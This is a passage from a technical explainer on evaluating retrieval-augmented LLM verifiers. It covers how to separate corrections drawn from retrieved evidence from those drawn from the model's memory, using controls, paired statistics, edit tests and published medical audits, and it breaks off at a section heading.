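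*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a similar reversal in much larger models. The paper is about search agents, which write their own queries and read the results, rather than verifiers, which check another model's draft. The researchers first tested the agents on existing search benchmarks without any tools. They gave each model four attempts per question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, a benchmark designed to require long web searches, the best closed-book score was 44.5%. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average was 38.9%.

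The evidence-blocked test used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of labelled documents. The researchers removed every document labelled as supporting an answer and left the irrelevant ones, including some that looked relevant but did not help. The agents could still search the library.

| Model | Closed-book | Evidence-blocked search |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
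| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with a useless search tool than with none. Agents that answered from memory would have scored about the same in both conditions, so the searches must have led them away from answers they could otherwise have given. Some of the 20-point drop may be due to the prompts rather than the documents, though. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation.

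The researchers also traced where the key information in each query came from. For every model they analysed, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When agents retrieved supporting evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation, a pattern they call "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

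To test searching without this help, they built a new benchmark of 335 questions. Each question depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, and they left out widely reported events. All 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop from BrowseComp as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the individual scores fell by 14 to 36.

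Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, since human searchers solved 30% of the questions they tried from BrowseComp and 31% from the new set. The ranking of the seven open models also changed, with GLM 5.1 falling from first to third and DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to second. Choosing a search agent by its BrowseComp score therefore partly selects for memorized knowledge.

A verifier may likewise abandon a right answer when the passages do not confirm it. In an invented example, a pipeline scores 74% when the verifier has the real evidence, 70% when it has no passages, and 60% when the developer removes only the supporting passages. The real evidence adds 4 points over having no passages. The 14-point gap between 74% and 60% overstates that benefit because the remaining passages, on their own, lower the score by 10 points.

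Unhelpful documents don't always lower a model's accuracy. In Jain and Vedam's main test, on 200 HotpotQA questions, the model answered 28.5% correctly with one important passage removed, compared with 22% in a separate run without any documents. The developer has to run both controls to find out whether unhelpful documents raise or lower a particular verifier's accuracy.

### What has to stay the same

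The generator should write its first drafts once, and every condition should reuse them, so that a difference between two runs can't come from different drafts. Even when Fasolino sent the model the same prompt twice, with little randomness in the settings, the two replies matched word for word in only 88.4% of 147 runs. This hardly affected the score, with 115 right answers in one set and 114 in the other.

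The developer should also save the passages and log what each prompt actually contained. In an earlier version of Fasolino's study, a programming error put an altered passage into the supposedly unaltered baseline. A reviewer noticed that 14 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 1 from wrong to right, whereas random variation should cause about as many changes in each direction. The corrected program confirms that the two baseline prompts are identical before it runs them. It also records each edit, because many edits had silently failed. Attempts to change a number in all three passages succeeded only 6% of the time. They usually failed because a passage contained no suitable number. A program that removes supporting passages can fail in the same way.

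Retries are harder to control because later drafts depend on how the verifier responded to the first. The developer can set the same maximum in every condition and record how many retries each one used. If the verifier rejects more drafts when it has evidence, the generator gets more chances to answer, which may account for some of the gain. It is also useful to run a baseline with no verifier that takes the most common answer from the same number of drafts.

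A verifier also adds computation, which can raise scores by itself. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single models with multi-agent systems, in which several models cooperate, while limiting total thinking tokens (the word fragments a model writes while reasoning). With a limit of 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0% and systems in which two models debate averaged 38.0%. With a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%. Tran and Kiela conclude that extra computation explains many of the reported advantages of multi-agent systems.

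Systems given the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. In Tran and Kiela's tests, Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning in a single call was well below the limit, while systems that made several calls produced more visible reasoning. The developer should therefore compare the tokens each system used, as far as the provider reports them.

Extra computation does not always explain the gains from adding verifiers. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system in which several verifiers check artificial web tasks for faults. The system used about as many tokens as a single verifier and raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 70.4% to 87.4%.

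### Dividing a gain between evidence and knowledge

Suppose the invented pipeline scores 62% with no verifier. The three main results are then:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 62% |
| Verifier, no evidence | 70% |
| Verifier, real evidence | 74% |

Of the 12 points gained from verification, the verifier's knowledge alone produces 8, and the passages it reads add the other 4. The generator had passages in every condition, so the 62% already includes any effect of retrieval on the drafts.

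The 4-point difference understates the value of the evidence, because some corrections could come from either the evidence or the verifier's own knowledge. If a passage places RYR2 on chromosome 1 and the verifier's own knowledge includes that location, the verifier will correct "19" with or without the passage. That correction counts toward both the 70% and the 74%, so subtracting one score from the other leaves it out. The passage could still have produced the correction by itself, and the evidence would matter more to a verifier with less knowledge.

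Suppose evidence alone would raise the score by 7 points, from 62% to 69%. The contribution of each factor then depends on which one the developer adds first:

| Order | Knowledge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then evidence | 8 | 4 |
| Evidence first, then knowledge | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes it as the amount a participant adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. The shares always add up to the total, here 12 points. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement and three others, two of which are that interchangeable participants get equal credit and that a participant that never changes the result gets none.

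Researchers already apply Shapley values to AI systems with several parts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies them to modules such as planning and reflection. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. On HotpotQA, tool access had a Shapley value of +0.177 in F1, while planning had a value of −0.029, meaning that it lowered the score on average. Reflection had almost no effect on HotpotQA (+0.004) but helped on mathematics problems (+0.065). The split between the contributions of retrieved evidence and the verifier's own knowledge could differ just as much between benchmarks.

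The Shapley value also hides how the two factors interact. Separately they would yield 8 + 7 = 15 points, but together they yield 12, and the method splits the 3-point overlap equally. This split is a convention and does not measure what caused the corrections that either factor could have produced alone. The overlap itself can be misleading because corrections that need both factors reduce it. In the original RYR2 example, the passage names the gene and the verifier's own knowledge supplies the gene's location. If that knowledge does not include which gene causes the disorder, the correction needs the passage too. Such a correction counts towards the 4 points for evidence even though the passage never mentions a chromosome.

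A developer should publish all four scores (62%, 69%, 70% and 74%), not just the averages of 5.5 and 6.5 points. Someone deciding whether to keep giving this verifier passages on similar questions needs the 4-point difference between 70% and 74%. Someone planning to use the system on private documents should pay more attention to the 7-point difference between 62% and 69%, because the verifier's own knowledge may be of little use there.

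### Estimating what evidence does alone

The 69% has to be estimated from questions whose answers the verifier doesn't know, which the closed-book runs have already identified. An ordinary run can't produce this figure because a developer can't switch off a model's memory. Telling the model to ignore what it remembers helps only somewhat, as GPT-4o's grading with false references showed.

In the invented test, 380 first drafts are wrong. Suppose the verifier doesn't know the answer for half of them, 190, and that real evidence produces a net gain of 35 right answers on the questions it doesn't know. If evidence helped at the same rate on the questions it does know, it would gain another 35 there, for a total of 70 in 1,000, or the 7 points.

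The weak part of this estimate is its assumption of equal rates. If the retriever finds fewer good passages on unfamiliar subjects, 7 points is too low. Counting the passages that contain the answer in each group will show whether this happens. Rewriting the questions with invented names avoids the familiarity problem, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the originals.

Another approach is to replace the verifier with a specialised model that only judges whether a passage supports an answer, like the one in *VeriCite*. This model may use less outside knowledge, but it may also read less well than the original verifier, so its result is only a rough check on the estimate.

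### Testing whether the evidence made a difference

A 4-point difference on 1,000 questions could still be chance. Since both runs use the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question:

| | Right without evidence | Wrong without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with evidence** | 650 | 90 |
| **Wrong with evidence** | 50 | 210 |

The evidence run has 650 + 90 = 740 right answers and the other has 650 + 50 = 700. The 860 questions on which the runs agree say nothing about which is better. If evidence made no difference overall, the 140 remaining questions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

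z = (90 − 50)/√(90 + 50) = 40/√140 ≈ 3.4

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the evidence probably adds between 1.7 and 6.3 points. Treating the runs as if they had used separate sets of questions would give a z of only 2.0, because this ignores how closely the two runs agree.

The table also shows 50 questions that the system answered correctly without the evidence but incorrectly with it. A developer should look at these, since the passages may have been wrong or the verifier may have misread them.

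An exact calculation is better than the formula for z when there are few disagreements. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 test cases, in which a new method fixes 8 failures and breaks 1 success. Nine fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 about 4% of the time.

The developer should work out how many questions the test needs before running it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, recommends enough questions for the expected z to reach 2.80. A test at the usual 5% significance level would then detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of questions required is

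N = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ²

where δ is the difference between the scores and d is the share of questions on which the runs disagree. With δ = 0.04 and d = 0.14, the test needs about 680 questions, so 1,000 is enough. A difference of 2 points with the same amount of disagreement would need about 2,700. Many medical test sets are smaller than that, and on 400 questions the smallest difference a developer could reliably detect would be about 5 points. A result of "no significant difference" between evidence and no evidence on such a set is weak support for a claim that the passages did nothing.

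These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If five questions come from the same article, one good passage may help with all five, so the test provides less information than the number of questions suggests. When Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a public leaderboard, 4 of the 9 differences were too small for the benchmark to resolve. That number rose to 6 when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. A developer can account for this dependence by drawing many random samples of whole articles, instead of single questions, and recalculating the difference for each sample. The same procedure gives a margin of error for the 5.5 and 6.5 points, which will usually be wider than the margin for the 4-point difference because the estimate for evidence alone rests on fewer questions.

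## Sorting corrected answers into leaked and evidence-based ones

Comparing whole runs shows how much a verifier's memory adds to the score, but not which corrections came from it. To identify those, a developer has to examine the corrections one at a time. The developer first lists every question on which the final answer differs from the generator's draft, along with the passages, both answers and the reference answer.

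The developer should count the drafts the verifier corrected separately from those it spoiled. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, 80 corrected drafts and 20 spoiled ones gave a net gain of 60. A verifier that corrected 300 drafts and spoiled 240 would have the same net gain but would be much worse to use in a hospital. The list should also include wrong answers that the verifier replaced with other wrong answers, which leave the score unchanged. The developer can remove changes that affect only the format.

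### Three questions about each correction

The developer asks three questions about every remaining change:

1. **Support.** Do the supplied documents support the new answer?
2. **Memory.** Does the verifier make the same correction over several runs without the documents?
3. **Edit.** Does the answer change when the developer edits the documents to give a different one?

**Support** is best checked by reading. An automatic search for the answer can easily go wrong when the answer is short. In the RYR2 example, a search for "1" would succeed in any passage that gives the disorder's full name, which ends in "type 1". A language model can do a first pass, and *Sufficient Context* (2024) prints prompts that ask whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer. (One of them has its two definitions swapped, so that "sufficient" means not sufficient, and anyone who copies it should correct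 this.) But a model that already knows where RYR2 is may find support that isn't there, much as some judges override the reference they should be using, so a person should check at least a sample.

Measuring the verifier's memory requires running it repeatedly on the same draft with no passages. If the verifier can only accept or reject, the developer should count how often it rejects the draft rather than how often the generator's retry is right.

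On multiple-choice questions, a verifier can reach the right answer by guessing. If it rejects the draft on a four-option question and guesses among the other three, it would be right in at least six of ten runs about 8% of the time, but in at least eight of ten only 0.3% of the time. A correction on such a question should therefore count as recurring only if it appears in at least eight of ten runs. On open-ended questions, a majority of the runs is enough. As with the closed-book answers, a correction that appears in at least one run but too few to count as recurring is unclear.

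**Edit** needs a new value that differs from both the draft and the remembered answer. Suppose the draft places RYR2 on chromosome 19, and the developer edits the passage to say the same. If the verifier then returns 19, it may have followed the passage or kept the draft. If the edited passage says chromosome 7 instead, an answer of 7 means the verifier followed the passage, 19 means it kept the draft, and 1 suggests it answered from memory.

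### Four labels

The answers to the three questions give each correction a label:

| Documents support the new answer | Recurs without documents | Follows the edit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Nothing to edit | Leaked |
| Yes | Yes | No | Leaked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Evidence-based |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Overdetermined |
| Yes | No | No | Undecided |
| No | No | Nothing to edit | Undecided |

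A correction is also undecided if one of the checks gives an unclear result that could change its label.

In one version of the RYR2 case, the passage gives the gene's location. The generator drafts "19", the verifier changes it to "1", and the passage supports the change. In ten runs without the passage, the verifier writes "1" nine times. When the developer edits the passage to put the gene on chromosome 7, the verifier writes "7". The correction is overdetermined, because the verifier would have produced it from memory and could also have taken it from the passage. If the verifier had never written "1" without the passage, the correction would be evidence-based. If it had still written "1" after the edit, the correction would count as leaked, even though the original passage gives the location.

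In the other version, the passage names the gene but gives no location. The verifier makes the same change, from "19" to "1", and again does so in nine of ten runs without the passage, so this correction is leaked.

The labels can also be counted. In the invented test, the verifier knew the answer to 72 of the 80 questions it corrected. Suppose that the memory runs agree with this, and that the passages support 52 of those 72 corrections and 6 of the other 8. If the verifier follows the edit in 44 of the 52 cases and in all 6, the 80 corrections divide as follows:

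| Label | Corrections |
|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 44 |
| Leaked | 28 |
| Evidence-based | 6 |
| Undecided | 2 |

It is fair to call only 28 of the 80 corrections leaked, but it is also fair to point out that memory would have been enough for 72 of the 80. The developer should publish all four counts so that readers can see both figures, as well as the more encouraging fact that the documents could have determined 50 of the answers.

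The same sorting applies to the 20 spoiled drafts. If a passage supported the original answer and the verifier replaced it with a wrong one that it also gives without documents, the error came from the verifier's memory. A developer who labels only the successful corrections would miss these errors.

### Edits that give the wrong result

The memory runs alone can't show whether a corrected answer was leaked, because a model that can produce an answer from memory may still take it from the documents. Abbas and colleagues tested this by editing the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B, a small generator. For 220 of the claims they tested, the model could produce the stated fact without documents. It followed the edit in 191 of those cases and kept the original value in the other 29, or 13%. For claims it could not produce without documents, it kept the original value only 3% of the time.

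The size of the edit also affects the result. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the same model kept the original in 4.6% of cases. The rate rose to 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model may have relied on the passage originally and used its memory only because the edited passage looked wrong. The developer should therefore choose a believable value and try a second one before labelling a correction as leaked. Chromosome 7 is a reasonable choice, but chromosome 40 is not, because humans don't have one.

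An incomplete edit causes the opposite problem. Abbas and colleagues at first changed only the body of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title rather than remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory. The RYR2 passage may give the location as "chromosome 1" in one sentence and as "1q43", the gene's exact position, in another, and both have to change.

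Stronger models may detect the manipulation. In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the edited value, gave the value it had memorized and disputed the source, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did. Detecting this conflict could be useful in a clinic, but if the verifier must return a single short answer, the developer will see only the value it chose.

### Questions with more than one step

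The RYR2 question takes two steps, from the disorder to the gene and from the gene to its chromosome. If the passage supplies only the first step, a verifier that can't name the gene from memory needs the passage to repeat the correction. The table then lists the correction as "undecided", although the chromosome clearly didn't come from the documents.

The developer can solve this by asking the three questions about each step. The passage supports "RYR2" and the verifier can't name the gene without it, so the gene step is evidence-based if the verifier's answer also changes to match an edit to the passage. To test the location step, the developer asks the verifier which chromosome carries RYR2, without giving it any documents. If it answers correctly in nine of ten runs, that step is leaked. The whole correction should then count as leaked too, because the passage doesn't confirm the final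 answer. But it should have a separate row in the results, because retrieval supplied the gene's name, which the verifier didn't know.

To test the gene step, the developer replaces RYR2 in the passage with a gene on a different chromosome, so that the right answer changes. One such gene is CALM1, which is on chromosome 14 and whose mutations cause a rarer type of the disorder. A verifier that now answers "14" has taken the gene from the passage and the location from memory. Mutations in CASQ2 cause type 2 of the disorder, but CASQ2 would not work for this test because it is on chromosome 1, like RYR2.

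Testing a verifier only on the whole question can badly underestimate how much it has memorized. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that chain together facts from the public database Wikidata. When the models had to recall the facts, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they had memorized every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. A verifier could therefore fail a two-step question from memory, yet easily recall the second fact once a passage supplies the first. Reasoning may help models combine the facts they recall, so the memory runs should use the same reasoning settings as the pipeline.

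A model's memory can raise its score even when the prompt contains every step. On six-step questions in the same study, Kimi scored 29% with invented names, and the other two models did no better than chance. With real names, the three models scored 36 to 71%. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) found that models still relied on parametric knowledge in multi-step questions even when told to use only the given context.

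### Why a citation is not proof

Checking a passage that the verifier cites for each correction, though much easier, doesn't show whether the answer came from that passage. A model can decide on an answer from memory and then accurately cite a source that agrees with it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual terms for this problem. It calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced it. Answering first and finding a source afterwards is called "post-rationalization". The paper also gives the reasoning behind the edit check: if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should either give a different answer or reach the same answer in another way.

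Their own experiment instead tested whether matching words could lead a model to cite a document. It used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, the researchers took a short phrase it had cited a source for, added it to a different document and asked again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

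The claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness is too strong, because the figure measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment also can't show that the answers came from memory, because a model could have read the answer in the right document and then chosen its citation by matching words.

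Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, this happened with 9 to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

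In one condition, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of the new answers, but the planted words don't explain this high rate. Without planting, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model already cited. Three search agents trained from the same model to produce correct answers were no more faithful than the original. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that all these results have another possible explanation, which is that a model citing a passage with the planted words may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages.

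van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped internal activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, and measured the effect on the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision relied heavily on simple cues, such as whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that a citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel to answering. This is one small model on simple questions, but the cue it used is also present in the RYR2 case, where the question and the passage name the same disorder.

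Medical results also suggest that a correct answer with a citation is weak evidence that the model used the cited passage. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed answers to 200 questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 retrieved passages was relevant. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on whether the cited passage was relevant, as one would expect if it already knew most of the answers.

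### Tools that check one claim at a time

Several tools automate the support check. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) sorts medical answers by whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer and whether a judging model rates the response as faithful to the passages. On 59 questions about clinical guidelines, the best system was 71% accurate, but retrieval found the answer for only 57.6%. The judge still gave the system an average faithfulness score of 0.84 out of 1.

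The "lucky guess" category contains the 33.9% of responses where retrieval missed the answer but the judge scored the response as faithful. The name is a little misleading, because the category doesn't require a correct answer. About 42 answers were correct and retrieval succeeded on 34 questions, so for at least about 8 correct answers the tool found no supporting passage. Those answers may have come from memory, but the tool matches text automatically and could have missed some support.

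Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, check longer biomedical answers in more detail. Their tool works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – stomach bleeding".
2. A group of small medical models estimates whether the retrieved passages entail each claim, contradict it or do neither.
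3. The tool looks up the claim in a knowledge graph, a database of medical entities and the relations between them. If the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, the tool combines the two. Otherwise it uses the text score alone.

The graph is meant to catch medically wrong claims that a passage seems to support. In the paper's example, the text models gave a score of 0.93 to the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The graph lowered the score to 0.18 because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in these children.

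Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where the combined and text-only verdicts differed, human annotators agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These figures can't both be right as described, because they add up to more than 100% and an annotator can agree with only one of two differing yes-or-no verdicts. The graph corrected 72% of the differing verdicts about drug side effects but only 51% of those about genes and diseases, so it would be a poor guide in a case like RYR2.

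The part of the tool most relevant to leakage is a score called SelfKnow. Ji and colleagues ran the text checker again without any passages, and it still marked about 20 to 33% of the claims as supported. The correct figure is zero because there was no text to support them, so the checker must have used its own knowledge or the wording of the claims. Anyone who uses such a tool for the support check should first run it without passages, then have a person read the passages for any claim that passed.

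Even a perfect claim checker would determine only whether the passage supports the claim. It couldn't distinguish an evidence-based correction from an overdetermined one, or from one that the verifier would have kept whatever the passage contained. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model trained to judge entailment could separate claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages. It did no better than chance on any of six generators, and three other entailment models did no better. They argue that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains the failure well for ordinary documents, but the edited passages in their test no longer contained the remembered value, so an accurate checker should have detected the mismatch. The entailment models were evidently also bad at judging whether a passage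 supports a claim.

### A claim-by-claim audit in cardiology

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is the most thorough published audit of a medical verifier. The researchers wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, 100 of them based on real patients from published case reports. A practising doctor reviewed every question.

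The pipeline retrieves documents after the model answers, which reverses the usual order. GPT-5.4 first answers without documents. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and much cheaper model, then splits the answer into claims, compares each general medical claim with five retrieved guideline passages, and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the process repeats up to three times.

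Masimov and colleagues compared four retrieval set-ups. One used large chunks of the guidelines, and the other three used small chunks and searched all the guidelines, only the right guideline, or only the right section of it. Three runs of each produced 1,920 final answers. Within a run, all four set-ups checked the same first answer, so differences in the first round of verdicts came from retrieval and the verifier's variability.

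The verifier refuted 606 claims in the first round, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. They found that 284 were true hallucinations, which contradicted the guidelines, and 235 were verifier errors, where the claim agreed with the guideline. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 matched a different version of the guideline. The share of refuted claims that were true hallucinations was 50.6% in the best set-up, which used small chunks from the right section, and 44.7% in the worst.

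Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim in different runs or set-ups. Grouping them left 160 distinct claims, which happens to equal the number of questions. The table shows what happened to them:

| Result of the audit | Times flagged | Distinct claims | Correct in the end | Weakened | Made wrong by rewriting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
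| Verifier error | 235 | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| Correct by another source | 50 | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Other guideline version | 37 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Corrections and damage need separate counts. The pipeline fixed 38 hallucinations, but it also turned 15 correct claims into errors after the verifier wrongly refuted them. It made another 17 correct claims vaguer until the verifier stopped flagging them.

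The verifier was still flagging 49 genuine errors in the final answers. Of these, 26 were hallucinations that the pipeline had failed to fix, 17 (about a third) were introduced by correction, three were guideline-version mismatches, and three were other new errors. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten, but they compare 284 claims with the 32 answers that contained the remaining errors. Comparing the 284 claims with the 49 remaining erroneous claims gives a factor of about six.

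Neither figure includes errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate those, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five that were wrong. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but even the low end, 95 errors, is well above 49, so the verifier had probably missed most of the remaining errors.

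A second verifier, GPT-5.4, judged all 606 refuted claims and 300 supported ones using the same prompt and passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.505, which is usually described as moderate. GPT-5.4 also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had found correct, so the models sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict. They may share false beliefs about cardiology or have misread the same difficult passages.

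The audit measures how often the verifier was wrong, but not how much of that error came from prior knowledge. The prompt told GPT-4.1-mini to use only the passages, but it may not have done so. It could have refuted a correct claim because it remembered an older threshold, because it misread a unit, or because the retriever found a recommendation for a different group of patients. Running the same 235 claims several times without passages would help separate these causes. If the verifier still refuted a claim, memory would be a likely reason.

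The successful corrections are just as hard to label. The published description of the rewriting prompt mentions the refuted claims and the verifier's one-sentence reasons, but no guideline passages. A reason might have quoted the correct threshold from a passage, or GPT-5.4 might have remembered it after learning that its first attempt was wrong. The guidelines support the 38 corrected claims, but without memory runs and edits, each could be leaked, evidence-based or overdetermined.

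Masimov and colleagues included a control for contamination. Three of the guidelines date from 2023 to 2025, and the fourth, on preventing heart disease, dates from 2021. Models are likely to have seen more of the 2021 guideline's advice in training, because it is more general and has had longer to spread. If a pipeline did much better on that guideline than on the newer ones, memory would be one possible explanation.

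This control is a weak test of memory. Only 10 of the 160 questions concern the 2021 guideline, and none of them describes a patient, while the 2025 guideline on heart valves has 80 questions, most of them about patients. A difference in scores could therefore come from the subject or the type of question instead of the date. The researchers do not split their results by guideline, and they say they can't rule out contamination, particularly for the 2021 guideline. A stronger control would use recommendations that changed between two versions of the same guideline. If the verifier refuted correct claims more often where the advice had changed, and its reasons matched the old advice, that would be good evidence that it was relying on memory.

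## What two published medical systems do and do not show

The cardiology researchers checked hundreds of claims by hand, but most developers of medical pipelines publish scores, and readers have to infer from those what the verifier contributed. Two systems built for the MedHopQA benchmark show how much readers can infer. In the system from DMIS Lab at Korea University, a strong model chooses among three answers and can also write its own. In MedHopper, one small model both drafts and checks the answers. Leakage from the verifier is possible in both systems, though MedHopper leaves less room for it, and neither team measured it.

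### The benchmark and its baseline

MedHopQA began as a shared task at BioCreative IX, a 2025 challenge in biomedical text processing. It has 1,000 scored questions about diseases, genes and chemicals, most of them related to rare diseases. According to *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025), the organisers based each question on two linked Wikipedia pages, so a system has to combine facts from both. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which chromosome contains the gene most commonly associated with hereditary haemochromatosis in people of Celtic descent. The gene is HFE, which is on chromosome 6.

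The organisers hid the scored questions among 10,000 public ones and withheld the answers. *MedHopQA* (2026), the paper on the finished benchmark, says they did this to reduce leaderboard gaming and contamination. The facts themselves are still likely to be familiar, because most language models have trained on Wikipedia.

GPT-4o gets about 60% of the answers right without any documents. The organisers' overview reports 60.2% for this baseline, while Taktashov and colleagues, who built MedHopper, list 59.1% in their copy of the leaderboard. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* (Jung, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the DMIS Lab system, also reports 60%, but for the 45 practice questions (27 right answers).

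Reports of the winning score vary more. The overview and the leaderboard copied by Taktashov and colleagues both list 87.3%, and the leaderboard names DMIS Lab as the winner. Jung and colleagues report 84% for their own winning entry. Scoring rules may explain some of the gap. The official scorer accepts synonyms, but the synonym lists aren't public, so Jung and colleagues used a stricter rule for their analyses. However, their table of official results also shows 84%, and the stricter rule shouldn't affect those results. The gap is as large as any effect of the verifier in their paper, so it is safest to compare scores only within one paper.

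The overview credits the improvement over the baseline to techniques such as RAG. Retrieval very likely helped, but the winning entry also used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both newer than GPT-4o. Without closed-book scores for those two models, we cannot tell how much of the 27-point lead came from the documents and how much from the newer models' greater built-in knowledge.

### Three answers and a decision maker

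The DMIS Lab system produces three candidate answers, each with a short answer and a longer explanation, and then chooses:

1. On the Query2Doc path, the system searches Wikipedia with the question and a model-written passage, and a model answers from the 200 best excerpts.
2. On the rationale path, a model writes an answer with its reasoning. The system uses that text as the search query, and a model again answers from the 200 best excerpts.
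3. On the web path, a model with a web search tool answers the question.
4. A decision maker compares the three candidates and picks the one it judges most accurate. If it finds none of them suitable, it answers the question itself.

In this design, a model's own knowledge can affect the results through the selection, the decision maker's own answers, and search queries that already contain the answer. The rationale path makes such queries more likely because its query is a model's attempt to answer from memory.

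As Jung and colleagues describe the comparison, the decision maker receives the candidates and their explanations but not the 200 excerpts. It therefore can't check the explanations against their sources and has to rely on how convincing they are, whether the candidates agree, and its own prior knowledge.

The researchers tested two versions. The table gives the exact-match score of each path on its own and of the whole system.

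| Part of the system | Challenge version, June 2025 | Later version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Query2Doc path | GPT-4o: 0.78 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.87 |
| Rationale path | o3 (query), GPT-4o (answer): 0.82 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.85 |
| Web path | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.81 | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.85 |
| Whole system, with its decision maker | o3: 0.84 | GPT-5.2: 0.87 |

The whole 2025 system scored 2 points more than its best path. Its decision maker, o3, was a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, which wrote two of the three candidates, so o3 may well have had knowledge that GPT-4o lacked. The whole 2026 system only equalled its best path, and the model writing its candidates was much stronger than before. If the verifier's memory did raise a score, it more likely did so in the 2025 version.

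### A memory step inside a retrieval score

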